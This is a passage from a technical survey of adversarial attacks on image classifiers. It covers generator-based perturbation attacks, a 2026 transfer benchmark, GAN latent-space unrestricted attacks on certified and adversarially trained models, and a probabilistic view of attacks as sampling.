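Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator for ten epochs on about 80,000 paintings, which comes to 800,000 evaluations. The number of pictures at which such a generator becomes cheaper depends heavily on the search it replaces:

| Search for each picture | Evaluations per picture | Pictures needed to break even |
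|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 800,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 80,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 8,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each | 200,000 | 4 |

This count leaves out the generator's own computation. If running the generator takes as much computation as running the classifier, and a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, then training takes the equivalent of 1.6 million evaluations and each later attack takes a third of one. The break-even point against ten-step PGD then rises from 80,000 pictures to about 166,000.

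An attacker with 1,000 images therefore has no reason to train a generator merely to save computation. A generator makes sense for someone who alters images continuously, needs each result within milliseconds, or has access to the classifier under attack only for a limited time. A defender who wants fresh adversarial examples during adversarial training would also have to keep retraining the generator, because each update changes the classifier.

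Targeted attacks require more training. If each generator can target only one label, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 1,000 generators. *GAP++* (2020) avoids this by giving the generator the target class as a second input.

### One pattern for many pictures

Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators for two tasks. In one, the generator takes a picture and returns a change made for it. In the other, it takes a fixed pattern of random numbers and returns a universal perturbation, which is a single change meant to fool the classifier on most pictures. Their system, GAP, multiplies the generator's output by

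min(1, ε / ‖output‖).

If the largest value in the output is 25 and the ℓ∞ bound is 10, every value shrinks to 40% of its size. This scaling always keeps the perturbation within the bound, whereas AdvGAN's size loss doesn't guarantee this.

GAP generated a separate perturbation for each picture, bounded at 10/255, and changed Inception v3's label on 98.3% of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and VGG-16's on 80.8%. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, it produced the chosen label on 89.1% of pictures, averaged over ten targets. A universal perturbation did so on 52.0%. Generating one perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds.

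The universal patterns often resembled the target class. Even the generators that made a separate change for each picture ended up producing simple patterns that worked for most pictures. These patterns varied in how well they worked on other classifiers. One universal perturbation that GAP trained against ResNet-152 fooled that classifier on 79.5% of pictures but fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%.

#### Training on paintings

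Naseer and colleagues changed the loss to improve transfer. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the classifier's output for the altered picture. Their relativistic loss subtracts the logits of the original picture from those of the altered one before applying the softmax, so it measures how far the perturbation moves the classifier's output.

The difference matters most for pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence. For example, a photograph might have logits of 7 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for sloth, before the generator has learned to change them. The panda's probability is then 0.997, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the panda logit is 0.997 − 1, or −0.003. With the relativistic loss, the differences between the altered and original logits are all 0, so the softmax gives each class a third and the slope is −0.67, a training signal about 200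 times as strong. In an experiment with a ResNet-152 surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the share of changed labels from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

The generator's training images did not have to resemble the images it attacked. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and applied it to 1,000 photographs with perturbations bounded by 16/255. It fooled ResNet-152 on 98.9% of them. The best attack that searched for a separate perturbation for each photograph, using the same surrogate, fooled ResNet-152 on 59.2%.

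The most extreme test gave weaker evidence. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on chest X-rays against a pneumonia classifier, then used it to attack ImageNet classifiers. At a bound of 32/255, it changed VGG-19's label on 88.1% of photographs, but random noise of the same size changed the label on 61.1%. At 10/255, it changed ResNet-50's label on 22.0% of photographs, and noise did so on 18.1%. Some of the attack's effect carried over from X-rays to photographs, but much of the high success rate at the larger bound came from the size of the change.

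#### Attacking single neurons

Later generators targeted the classifier's middle layers instead of its output. LTP is trained to maximise the squared distance between the middle-layer activations for the original and altered pictures. Classifiers with different designs often share simple features, such as stripes or textures, so attacks that disrupt these features should transfer better to other classifiers than attacks that shift one network's final logits.

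Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined how LTP affects a 512-neuron layer of VGG-16. Here a neuron is a whole channel, which applies the same filter across the picture. LTP strongly disrupted one neuron and left about 83% largely unaffected. The most disrupted neurons all responded to circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every picture. Although LTP takes the picture as input, in practice its perturbations are nearly universal.

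NAT trains a separate generator for each chosen neuron. Its loss for neuron j is

−‖fʲ(x) − fʲ(x_adv)‖²,

where fʲ is the neuron's activation map. Nakka and Alahi first trained 512 generators on 3.12% of ImageNet's training pictures, at 15 minutes each. They kept the 40 that transferred best to DenseNet-121 and trained those on the full set. The short runs alone add up to 128 hours and about 16 passes through ImageNet. If each full run makes at least one pass through the 1.2 million pictures, the total is some 67 million evaluations, enough for ten-step PGD on 6.7 million pictures.

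With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a bound of 10/255, NAT, the top-ranked generator, changed the labels of 16 convolutional classifiers on 84.0% of pictures on average, compared with 71.5% for LTP. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate, instead of sliding small filters across it as convolutional networks do. On seven vision transformers, NAT averaged 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier generator, but on ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, its 18.0% was slightly below the earlier generator's 19.2%.

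When the attacker could try ten generators in turn, the average success rate on transformers rose to 44.9%, and with all 40 it reached 53.5%. An attack counts as successful here if any attempt works, while the older methods had only one generator each. The attacker also needs to see the victim model's outputs to know which attempt worked.

The generators also worked against classifiers for other kinds of images. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes another generator, trained on ImageNet and then used with frozen weights to attack classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft. Against classifiers of the same three subjects, one NAT generator reduced average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9%.

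### The 2026 transfer benchmark

These papers use different surrogates, bounds and test images, so their figures are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reran more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a bound of 16/255. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless they state otherwise, and the victims are seven other ordinary classifiers and five defences. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the attacks, and its last column averages over all 13 systems, including the surrogate.

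| Attack | Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | Search | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Search | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
| GRA | Search | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 49.7 | 67.9 |
| MEF | Search | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 77.5 |
| OPS | Search | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 91.2 |
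| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 68.1 | 90.1 | 18.1 | 27.0 | 41.2 | 52.2 |
| Naseer and colleagues | Generator | 97.1 | 99.2 | 38.3 | 68.7 | 42.1 | 69.6 |
| DSVA | Generator | 68.0 | 90.3 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 42.5 | 58.5 |
| LTP | Generator | 99.6 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 94.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |

Iterative FGSM, the repeated gradient-sign attack, almost always fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, but rarely fools the vision transformers ViT and Swin. Its perturbation follows the details of ResNet-50's gradient too closely to work on many other models. The stronger attacks rely less on those details. MI-FGSM keeps a running average of past gradients. GRA averages the gradient over several points near the current picture and damps changes that keep reversing direction. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high when the picture changes slightly. OPS applies many random transformations and small changes to the picture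 while computing the gradient.

Generators outperform the basic gradient attack. LTP fools ViT seven times as often as iterative FGSM does, and on VGG-16 it beats every search in the table. But the large advantage that Naseer and colleagues reported in 2019 has not lasted. Their generator fools ViT less often than GRA does, and LTP fools it much less often than MEF and OPS do. The early lead was partly due to the weak searches available for comparison.

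The rows may also differ in their surrogates, and Wang and colleagues don't name one in their table of generator results. Three of the table's seven generators, including GE-AdvGAN and DSVA, score about 18 to 22 points lower on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which would be odd if they had trained against ResNet-50. DSVA trains on features from two self-supervised networks, at least one of them a transformer, which may explain its relatively good result on ViT. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack directly, partly because attackers can combine them. They also call for future papers to report how much computation attacks use, since many of the better searches evaluate several gradients per step. A search that uses 20 gradients in each of ten steps needs 200 evaluations per picture, and its total computation would match that of Naseer and colleagues' generator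 after 4,000 pictures.

The benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the victim's label is wrong, even if the victim also mislabels the unmodified picture. Nearly every attack scores between 38% and 50% on the adversarially trained classifier, including iterative FGSM, which barely transfers to any other classifier. In the targeted tests, where an ordinary error seldom matches the chosen label, every attack except OPS scores 0.3% or less on this classifier. Targeted attacks are harder in any case, but the pattern suggests that ordinary errors make up most of the roughly 40% success rate in the untargeted tests.

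If the classifier mislabelled 38 of every 100 unmodified pictures and those errors remained, LTP's 41.1% would mean that it fooled the classifier on only 3.1 of the other 62, or 5%. GRA's 49.7% would correspond to 19%. Ordinary errors could also account for most of iterative FGSM's 7.5% on ViT, since no other untargeted attack in the benchmark scores lower there.

LTP's success rate depends heavily on the test conditions. It fooled ViT on 53.5% of pictures in this benchmark, but changed ViT-B/16's label on 11.7% in Nakka and Alahi's tests. They used a bound of 10/255 instead of 16/255 and VGG-16 as the surrogate. They also counted changed labels, so a picture that the classifier already got wrong did not automatically count as a success.

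## Searching a GAN for misclassified images

AdvGAN's generator alters an existing image, whereas Song and colleagues generate adversarial images from scratch. They train a GAN to generate images of a requested class, then search for a latent vector that produces an image people assign to that class but the victim classifier doesn't. The search changes only the latent vector, not the GAN or the classifier.

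### The loss and the search

Let g(z, s) be the image that the generator makes from latent vector z for the source class s. The attacker wants the victim to give this image the target label t. Song and colleagues minimise

L = L_fool + λ₁·L_near + λ₂·L_class,

where the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms:

- L_fool: −log f(t | g(z, s)), where f is the victim's probability for label t
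- L_near: the average of max(0, |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε) over all entries of z
- L_class: −log c(s | g(z, s)), where c is the auxiliary classifier's probability for class s

The first term falls as the victim gives the target label a higher probability. The second keeps z near a random starting vector z⁰ by adding to the loss when any entry moves more than ε. Without this term, the search might end at the same image of a class every time. The third term is lower for images that the auxiliary classifier, which learned the classes during GAN training, still assigns to the source class. This classifier stands in for a human judge and is useful only if the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesise they do.

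Suppose the latent vector has 100 entries, with ε = 0.1 and λ₁ = 100. Moving one entry by 0.35 adds 0.25 to the loss. Raising the target label's probability from 10% to 50% lowers the first term by log 5, or about 1.6. If the search moves six entries that far to get this increase, it adds 1.5 and the loss still falls, but moving seven adds 1.75 and the loss rises.

For a targeted attack, the search runs as follows:

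1. Draw a random latent vector z⁰ and set z to z⁰.
2. Generate the image g(z, s) and pass it to the victim and the auxiliary classifier.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to z.
4. Move z a small step against the gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, between 100 and 500 in the experiments.
6. Keep the image if the victim gives it label t. Otherwise return to step 1.

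The victim's gradient still guides the search. PGD uses it to change the colour values directly, whereas this method passes it back through the generator. Writing x for g(z, s), the chain rule gives

∂L_fool/∂z = (∂L_fool/∂x) · (∂g(z, s)/∂z).

This gradient has the same form as the one in AdvGAN's training, except that the second factor describes the effect of each latent entry instead of each generator weight. The search starts afresh for every image, while AdvGAN's training adjusts the weights for all images at once. For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes −log of the highest probability among the wrong classes.

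### What a certificate guarantees

Song and colleagues first tried the search on two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. A certificate proves that no change to a picture within ε can alter the classifier's label, whereas PGD can miss changes that do.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple. In the earlier linear example, no allowed change could raise the wrong class's logit by more than 4.7, so a photograph with a logit below −4.7 is certain to keep its label. In a neural network, the slopes change from point to point, and the gradient at the original picture can be misleading. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, therefore use the steepest slopes anywhere in the allowed region. If m(x) is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, then for every picture x̃ within ε of x,

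m(x̃) ≤ m(x) + ε · (largest value of ‖∇m‖₁ in the region),

where ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. If the right-hand side is negative, no allowed change can make the wrong class win. Finding the largest value exactly is intractable in general, so they replace it with a somewhat larger number that they can compute by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. They also include this number in the training loss, so that training lowers it. Their network has one hidden layer and an ordinary test error of 4.2%. Its certificate guarantees that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise the test error above 35%.

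Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handle deeper networks by loosening each neuron. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, a) for an input a. Suppose the allowed changes to a picture can move a anywhere between −1 and 3. When a is 0, the real neuron outputs 0, but the loosened one may output anything from 0 to 0.75. Loosening every neuron turns finding the worst case into a linear program, and Wong and Kolter bound its answer with a backward pass through a slightly modified network. If no allowed change alters the loosened network's label, none can alter the real network's label. Their convolutional MNIST classifier has a guaranteed test error below 5.8% for changes of up to 0.1.

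Both figures are upper limits, and the true worst-case error may be lower. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) later gave tighter certificates, even for networks trained to do well on an older kind of certificate.

### The test on certified classifiers

Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images per digit against each of the two classifiers, all of which that classifier mislabelled. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image, and a majority vote decided its label. Workers could answer "N/A" if an image showed no digit. Majority votes on ordinary MNIST digits matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

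The majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and in 88.8% of those made against Wong and Kolter's. The certificates cap the classifiers' error under bounded attacks at 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively.

These results are consistent with the certificates, which cover only pictures within 0.1 of a given digit. An image drawn from scratch may not be that close to any test digit. A certificate for a new image guarantees only that its label stays the same nearby, and Wong and Kolter point out that this label could still be wrong. If the classifier labels a generated 7 as "2", there may be a valid proof that it also labels every picture within 0.1 of that image as "2".

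The percentages also measure different things. The 5.8% is a share of all test digits. The 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier, so it measures how often such images were genuine errors, not how often the classifier errs on generated digits.

A bounded attack can reach similar success rates if its bound is large enough, but the changes become easier to see. With a bound of 0.31, PGD fooled Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier on 86.0% of digits, and with a bound of 0.2 it fooled Wong and Kolter's on 83.5%. Song and colleagues paired adversarial images with real digits and asked people which was synthetic. People picked out the PGD images 92.9% of the time for the first classifier and 87.6% for the second, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the GAN images. Guessing would give 50%, so the GAN images looked more natural than the PGD images, but people could still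 often tell them from real digits.

### Adversarially trained classifiers and transfer

Song and colleagues also made targeted attacks on three robust classifiers. One was Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The other two were residual networks, one for SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, and one that labels the celebrity faces in CelebA as female or male. In a second version of the attack, the search could also add a little noise to the generated image:

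x = g(z, s) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

Here τ has one entry per colour value, and the search adjusts it together with z. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise never exceeds ε_attack, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets.

The table gives the percentage of test pictures on which the bounded attacks, which were untargeted, succeeded. The GAN figures are again the percentage of misclassified images in which people saw the intended class.

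| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Bounded attack | GAN search | GAN search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Residual network, SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Residual network, CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

Adversarial training therefore gave little protection against images outside the regions it covered. The SVHN result is the least striking, because that classifier had little resistance to bounded attacks either.

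Song and colleagues tested transfer by giving five other classifiers the human-confirmed images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | GAN images | GAN images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' design, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| Residual network, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
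| Residual network, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Without noise, the images transferred poorly. An ordinarily trained network of the same design as the attacked classifier got 95.1% of them right, so most were not especially strange or ambiguous digits. The search had mainly found errors specific to one classifier. Adding noise made the images transfer better to four of the five classifiers, but the noise bound of 0.3 is three times the distance that the two certificates cover.

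### How strong the evidence is

How often people confirmed the intended digit varied widely by digit. For images made against the two certified classifiers, they confirmed 96.8% and 96.3% of the intended 8s, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s. Without the 1s, the overall rates would be 90.8% and 92.3%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small change in its shape may make it look like another digit or like none.

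The auxiliary classifier was meant to prevent such failures, but Song and colleagues set its weight λ₂ to zero in every MNIST experiment. The loss then had no term that directly required the image to show the requested digit, so only the generator and the limit on latent movement preserved the digit.

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the classifier to fail before the generator does. For a random linear function with independent, bounded weights, a limited change to the inputs shifts the average output less when there are few inputs and many outputs. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. A small change to the latent vector should therefore affect the classifier's scores more than the generated image. The argument treats trained networks as if they had random weights, and Song and colleagues acknowledge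 that they haven't proved it for nonlinear functions. For the digit 1, the search failed about half the time.

Majority voting is also a fairly lenient test. All five workers agreed on a label for only about half of the images, though the share varied by dataset. Many of the images would have failed in the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, which requires every judge to agree.

The GAN was also trained on more data than the classifiers. Song and colleagues used all the available images, including the test images, assuming that attackers can collect many pictures. The classifiers were trained only on the training images. For MNIST, the GAN had 70,000 images and the classifiers had 60,000, which probably matters little, since Mądry and colleagues' network gets 98.4% of the test digits right. For SVHN, the GAN had 630,420 and the classifiers had 73,257, so some of the errors may involve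 styles of house number that were rare in the classifier's training data.

Song and colleagues chose digits and faces, and avoided CIFAR-10, so that workers could label the images with little ambiguity. The images are also small and have few classes, which makes them easier for a GAN to generate. The results therefore provide little evidence about large photographs with 1,000 possible labels, though later researchers have run latent searches against robust ImageNet classifiers.

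### PGD as a special case

The version with noise contains something very close to PGD. Song and colleagues replace the GAN with a function that only looks up stored images, so that g(z, s) returns the z-th test image of class s and z is a whole number instead of a list. They draw z⁰ at random and let λ₁ grow without limit, which fixes z at z⁰. With λ₂ = 0, the auxiliary classifier drops out too. The search can then change only the noise, and it minimises

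−log f(t | x₀ + ε_attack · tanh(τ)),

where x₀ is the stored image. This is a targeted attack within an ℓ∞ bound of ε_attack. The aim is the same as in PGD, but here tanh replaces the projection, and the search normalises the gradient for τ instead of taking its sign.

The bounded and unrestricted attacks use the same loss to fool the victim but differ in which images they can reach. The bounded attack fixes z and can reach only images within ε_attack of x₀. The unrestricted attack, which uses a GAN and no noise, can reach any image the generator produces from a z near z⁰, however far that image is from a stored one. The connection between the two attacks also has a general probabilistic form.

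Song and colleagues extend the linear explanation of adversarial examples to the latent vector z. If the victim classifier's score is roughly linear in z, many small latent changes can add up, just as many small pixel changes do. A latent vector usually has far fewer entries than an image has colour values, but each entry can affect the whole image.

### AT-GAN: a generator that needs no search

Searching for every image separately is slow. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead retrain the generator so that almost any latent vector gives an adversarial example. They first train an ordinary class-conditional GAN. They then make a copy of its generator and train the copy against the victim with the loss

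α·loss(G_attack(z, s), t) + β·‖G_original(z, s) + ρ − G_attack(z, s)‖₂.

The first term moves the victim's prediction towards label t. The second keeps each new image close to the one the original generator would make from the same latent vector, apart from a small amount of random noise ρ. This constrains the results, although Wang, He and colleagues call them "non-constrained". In effect, AT-GAN learns to alter generated images much as AdvGAN learns to alter photographs.

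On four MNIST classifiers trained to resist iterated attacks, AT-GAN succeeded on 90.0% to 99.7% of images. Song and colleagues' latent search succeeded on 44.5% to 87.8%, and PGD on 5.9% to 81.1%. Making 1,000 images took AT-GAN 0.2 seconds and the latent search at least two and a half minutes. AT-GAN's time excludes training, which an attacker has to repeat for each new target classifier.

The evidence that people would agree with the intended labels is weaker for AT-GAN than for the latent search. Wang, He and colleagues compared sample images by eye and marked some as unrealistic. They also used t-SNE, which places similar images near each other, to plot adversarial and real images together. AT-GAN's images fell into separate clusters by class, as real test images do, while those of the other attacks were more mixed. Neither check replaces having people vote on each image's label, so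 the 99.7% success rate may include images that people would label differently.

AT-GAN's advantage did not always carry over to other classifiers. Its face images fooled an ordinarily trained second classifier 63.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the latent search. They fooled an adversarially trained version of that classifier 17.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the latent search.

### Searching with labels alone

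Both methods need the victim's gradient, at least during training. An attacker who sees only the victim's label can still search a latent space by testing which small changes preserve a wrong label. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) runs this kind of search on pixels. It starts with a picture that already has the target label and moves it towards the source picture, which the result should resemble, stopping near the boundary where the label changes. There it tries small random changes, reverses those that lose the target label, and averages the full set.

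Suppose there are two numbers to adjust, and the changes (1, 0) and (0, −1) keep the target label while (−1, 0) and (0, 1) lose it. Reversing the last two and averaging all four gives (0.5, −0.5). Raising the first number and lowering the second should therefore move the picture away from the boundary, leaving room for another move towards the source.

*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) moved this search into the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic faces. The attack, Latent-HSJA, uses an encoder to turn the source and target photographs into latent vectors of 9,216 numbers. It then moves the adversarial vector closer to the source vector while keeping the target label. Every image it keeps has that label, so its success rate is 100% by construction, and the attack should be judged by how closely the final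 face resembles the source.

Na and colleagues measured this on a classifier that recognises 307 people. More similar faces have a higher SIM, a similarity score from face-recognition research, and a lower LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference.

| Queries | HSJA in pixels, SIM / LPIPS | Latent-HSJA, SIM / LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569 / 0.287 | 0.719 / 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 / 0.132 | 0.797 / 0.061 |
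| 20,000 | 0.895 / 0.029 | 0.819 / 0.049 |

The latent search is better early on because it changes broad features of the face instead of leaving visible noise, but the pixel search overtakes it later. The comparison also favours the latent search because Na and colleagues measured its result against the GAN's reconstruction of the source photograph instead of the original. The scores therefore don't account for detail lost in the reconstruction.

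With permission, they also attacked Clarifai's commercial service, which recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Five attacks of about 20,000 queries each gave an average SIM of 0.694. At $0.001 per query, one image costs about $20. They acknowledge that the resulting image is sometimes unsuitable even when the latent vectors are close. This is a serious problem for faces, because a face partway between two people may not clearly show either one.

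Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the reconstruction problem by returning to an existing picture. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses a picture into a latent vector and a decoder G reconstructs it. For an original picture x₀ with latent vector zₛ = E(x₀), the altered picture is

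x = x₀ + G(z) − G(zₛ).

If z equals zₛ, the two reconstructions cancel and the picture is the original. Otherwise, the picture is the original plus the difference between them. The search moves z along a semicircle between zₛ and the current boundary point. No point on this path is further from zₛ than the boundary point, so the latent change never grows.

Khine and colleagues argue that using differences doubles the possible dimensions of the search from k to 2k, where k is the length of the latent vector. Their proof establishes 2k only as an upper limit, and it allows both ends of the difference to vary. But zₛ is fixed in any one attack, so the reachable images have at most k dimensions. The improvement more likely comes from preserving the original image's detail.

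In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, they report changes about one-sixth the size of those made by CGBA, the pixel attack from which they took the semicircular path. After 10,000 queries, the average ℓ2 distance was 12.8 for their attack and 77.9 for CGBA. Ordinary HSJA, the best competing attack, reached 21.6, so the improvement over it was about 1.7-fold. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, CGBA's changes were smaller than theirs, averaging 1.7 against 3.1.

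Their comparison with Latent-HSJA is less reliable. On faces, they report a SIM of 0.9995 after 5,000 queries, against 0.797 for Latent-HSJA. Their Latent-HSJA scores are identical to those Na and colleagues published in 2022, which suggests they did not rerun it on their own classifier and pictures. They also describe SIM as structural similarity, which differs from a face-recognition score.

The targeted attacks may also need more than labels. Khine and colleagues start from a latent vector for a picture of the target class, but the decoded image sometimes loses that label. When it does, they adjust the vector for up to 50 steps to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which requires a classifier's gradient. An attacker who sees only the victim's labels would need a surrogate classifier for this step, or a different starting picture.

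## One formula for both kinds of attack

Song and colleagues' latent search turns into something close to PGD only in an extreme case, where a table of stored images replaces the GAN. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, offer a more general connection. They treat an adversarial image as a random draw from a distribution that is the product of two others:

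p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x).

The victim distribution, p_vic, gives higher probability to images that the victim classifier assigns to the target label t. The distance distribution, p_dis, gives higher probability to images similar to the original image x₀. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the product must be rescaled before its probabilities add up to one. An image is likely to be drawn only if neither factor is too small. Bounded and unrestricted attacks differ mainly in their choice of p_dis.

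### From the objective to the product

The formula follows from the sum of a distance and a loss that Szegedy and colleagues minimised. With a separate weight for each part, the sum is

L(x) = c₁·D(x₀, x) + c₂·loss(x, t),

where D is the distance. An ordinary optimiser moves downhill on L and stops at a minimum. Langevin sampling also moves downhill, but it adds random noise at every step:

x_new = x − (h/2)·∇L(x) + √h·z.

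Here h sets the step size, ∇L(x) is the gradient, and z holds a fresh random number for each colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Any colour value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 returns to the nearest end of it. The image never settles, because the gradient keeps pulling it towards low values of L while the noise keeps scattering it. After many small steps, the distribution of the image approaches

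p(x) ∝ exp(−L(x)).

A one-dimensional example shows how the two forces balance. If L(x) = x²/2, the slope is x and each step gives x_new = (1 − h/2)·x + √h·z. If the variance is v before a step, it is (1 − h/2)²·v + h after it. The variance stays the same when v = 1/(1 − h/4), which is 1.026 for h = 0.1. As h shrinks, this value approaches 1, the variance of the distribution proportional to exp(−x²/2).

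The exponential of a sum is a product, so

exp(−L(x)) = exp(−c₁·D(x₀, x)) · exp(−c₂·loss(x, t)).

The first factor gives p_dis and the second gives p_vic. With the cross-entropy loss, the second factor is the victim's probability for label t, raised to the power c₂. When c₂ = 1, the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with p_dis as the prior and the victim's probability as the likelihood.

Suppose that only three images are possible. The table shows how often each would be drawn for two values of c₂.

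| Image | p_dis | Victim's probability for t | Share of draws, c₂ = 1 | Share of draws, c₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the original | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Slightly altered | 0.09 | 0.50 | 80.6% | 1.0% |
| Heavily altered | 0.01 | 0.99 | 17.7% | 99.0% |

At c₂ = 1, most draws produce the image that scores fairly well on both factors. At c₂ = 10, the victim classifier's factor outweighs similarity to the original. The product therefore guarantees neither a wrong label nor a recognisable image.

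The original formula is for targeted attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives an untargeted version, in which p_vic is proportional to exp(c₂·loss(x, y)), where y is the correct label. This version favours images with a high loss on the correct label, whichever wrong label the classifier assigns.

### Choosing the distance distribution

If D is the squared ℓ2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original, with variance 1/(2c₁) for every colour value. Its density depends only on the ℓ2 length of a change, so shifting every edge by one pixel is as probable as random speckle of the same length. People see the shifted image as the same picture in a slightly different place. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik therefore replace the Gaussian with a generative model fitted to images that resemble the original. Such a model can allow large changes of some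 kinds and almost no change of other kinds.

The effect is easiest to see with a Gaussian whose variances differ by direction. Let S be its covariance, and let the victim distribution be proportional to exp(c·w·x), where w·x is a linear score for the target label. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is

−½·(x − x₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x₀) + c·w·x.

The product peaks at x = x₀ + cSw, where its gradient is zero. The product is also a Gaussian with covariance S, so this peak is its mean. The attack moves the mean by cSw, which is the victim's gradient w stretched or shrunk by S and scaled by c.

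Suppose we describe a handwritten digit with two numbers: its slant, which varies a lot between writers, and the strength of a faint checkerboard pattern, which hardly varies. The victim's score has weights w = (0.1, 1), so a one-unit change in the pattern's strength changes the score ten times as much as a one-unit change in slant.

| Variances (slant, pattern) | c | Move of the mean | Rise in w·x |
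|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | (0.1, 1) | 1.01 |
| 1, 0.01 | 1 | (0.1, 0.01) | 0.02 |
| 1, 0.01 | 50.5 | (5.05, 0.505) | 1.01 |

With equal variances, the move is a plain gradient step, mostly along the checkerboard direction. With realistic variances, the same c barely changes the score. Matching the first row's change in score takes a c of 50.5 and a move five times as long, but most of that move changes the slant, which is how digits naturally vary.

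The longer move is also more plausible under the realistic distribution. The plain step (0.1, 1) adds ten standard deviations of checkerboard, while the longer move goes about five standard deviations in each direction, which makes its probability density about 40 billion times as high. The longer move is the most natural change under the fitted distribution that raises the score by 1.01, but a slant five standard deviations from the original is still extreme and may be too large for people to accept.

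### Where PGD fits

A hard ℓ∞ bound corresponds to a p_dis that is constant within ε of the original and zero outside. With this p_dis, targeted PGD searches for the peak of the product instead of sampling from it. Minimising L is likewise a limiting case of sampling, because the samples concentrate around the minimum as c₁ and c₂ grow together.

For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a typical draw from the Gaussian p_dis lies far from the distribution's peak, which is the original image. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for each value, the ℓ2 distance is about √150,528 × 0.01, or 3.9. Nearly all of that distance is random noise that doesn't help the attack, whereas an optimiser can use all of its allowed distance for changes that fool the victim.

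Several researchers have nevertheless described PGD as a kind of sampler. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) calls it a biased sampler because it starts from a real image and adds no noise along the way. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir treat PGD with random restarts as drawing from an implicit adversarial distribution. This view fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that restarts end at distinct pictures with similar losses, but those pictures need not occur in the proportions the product would give.

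In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) derive a Langevin-based attack for adversarial training that includes PGD as a special case. They prove that, under mild conditions, an average over a suitable distribution of perturbations can replace the worst-case loss in adversarial training. In the version they solve exactly, a perturbation's weight is proportional to max(0, loss − μ) for a threshold μ. With a threshold of 1, perturbations with losses of 2 and 4 get weights in the ratio 1 to 3. Exponential weights, as in the untargeted product with c₂ = 1, would give a ratio of 1 to 7.4. So even if PGD counts as sampling, it doesn't necessarily sample from the product.

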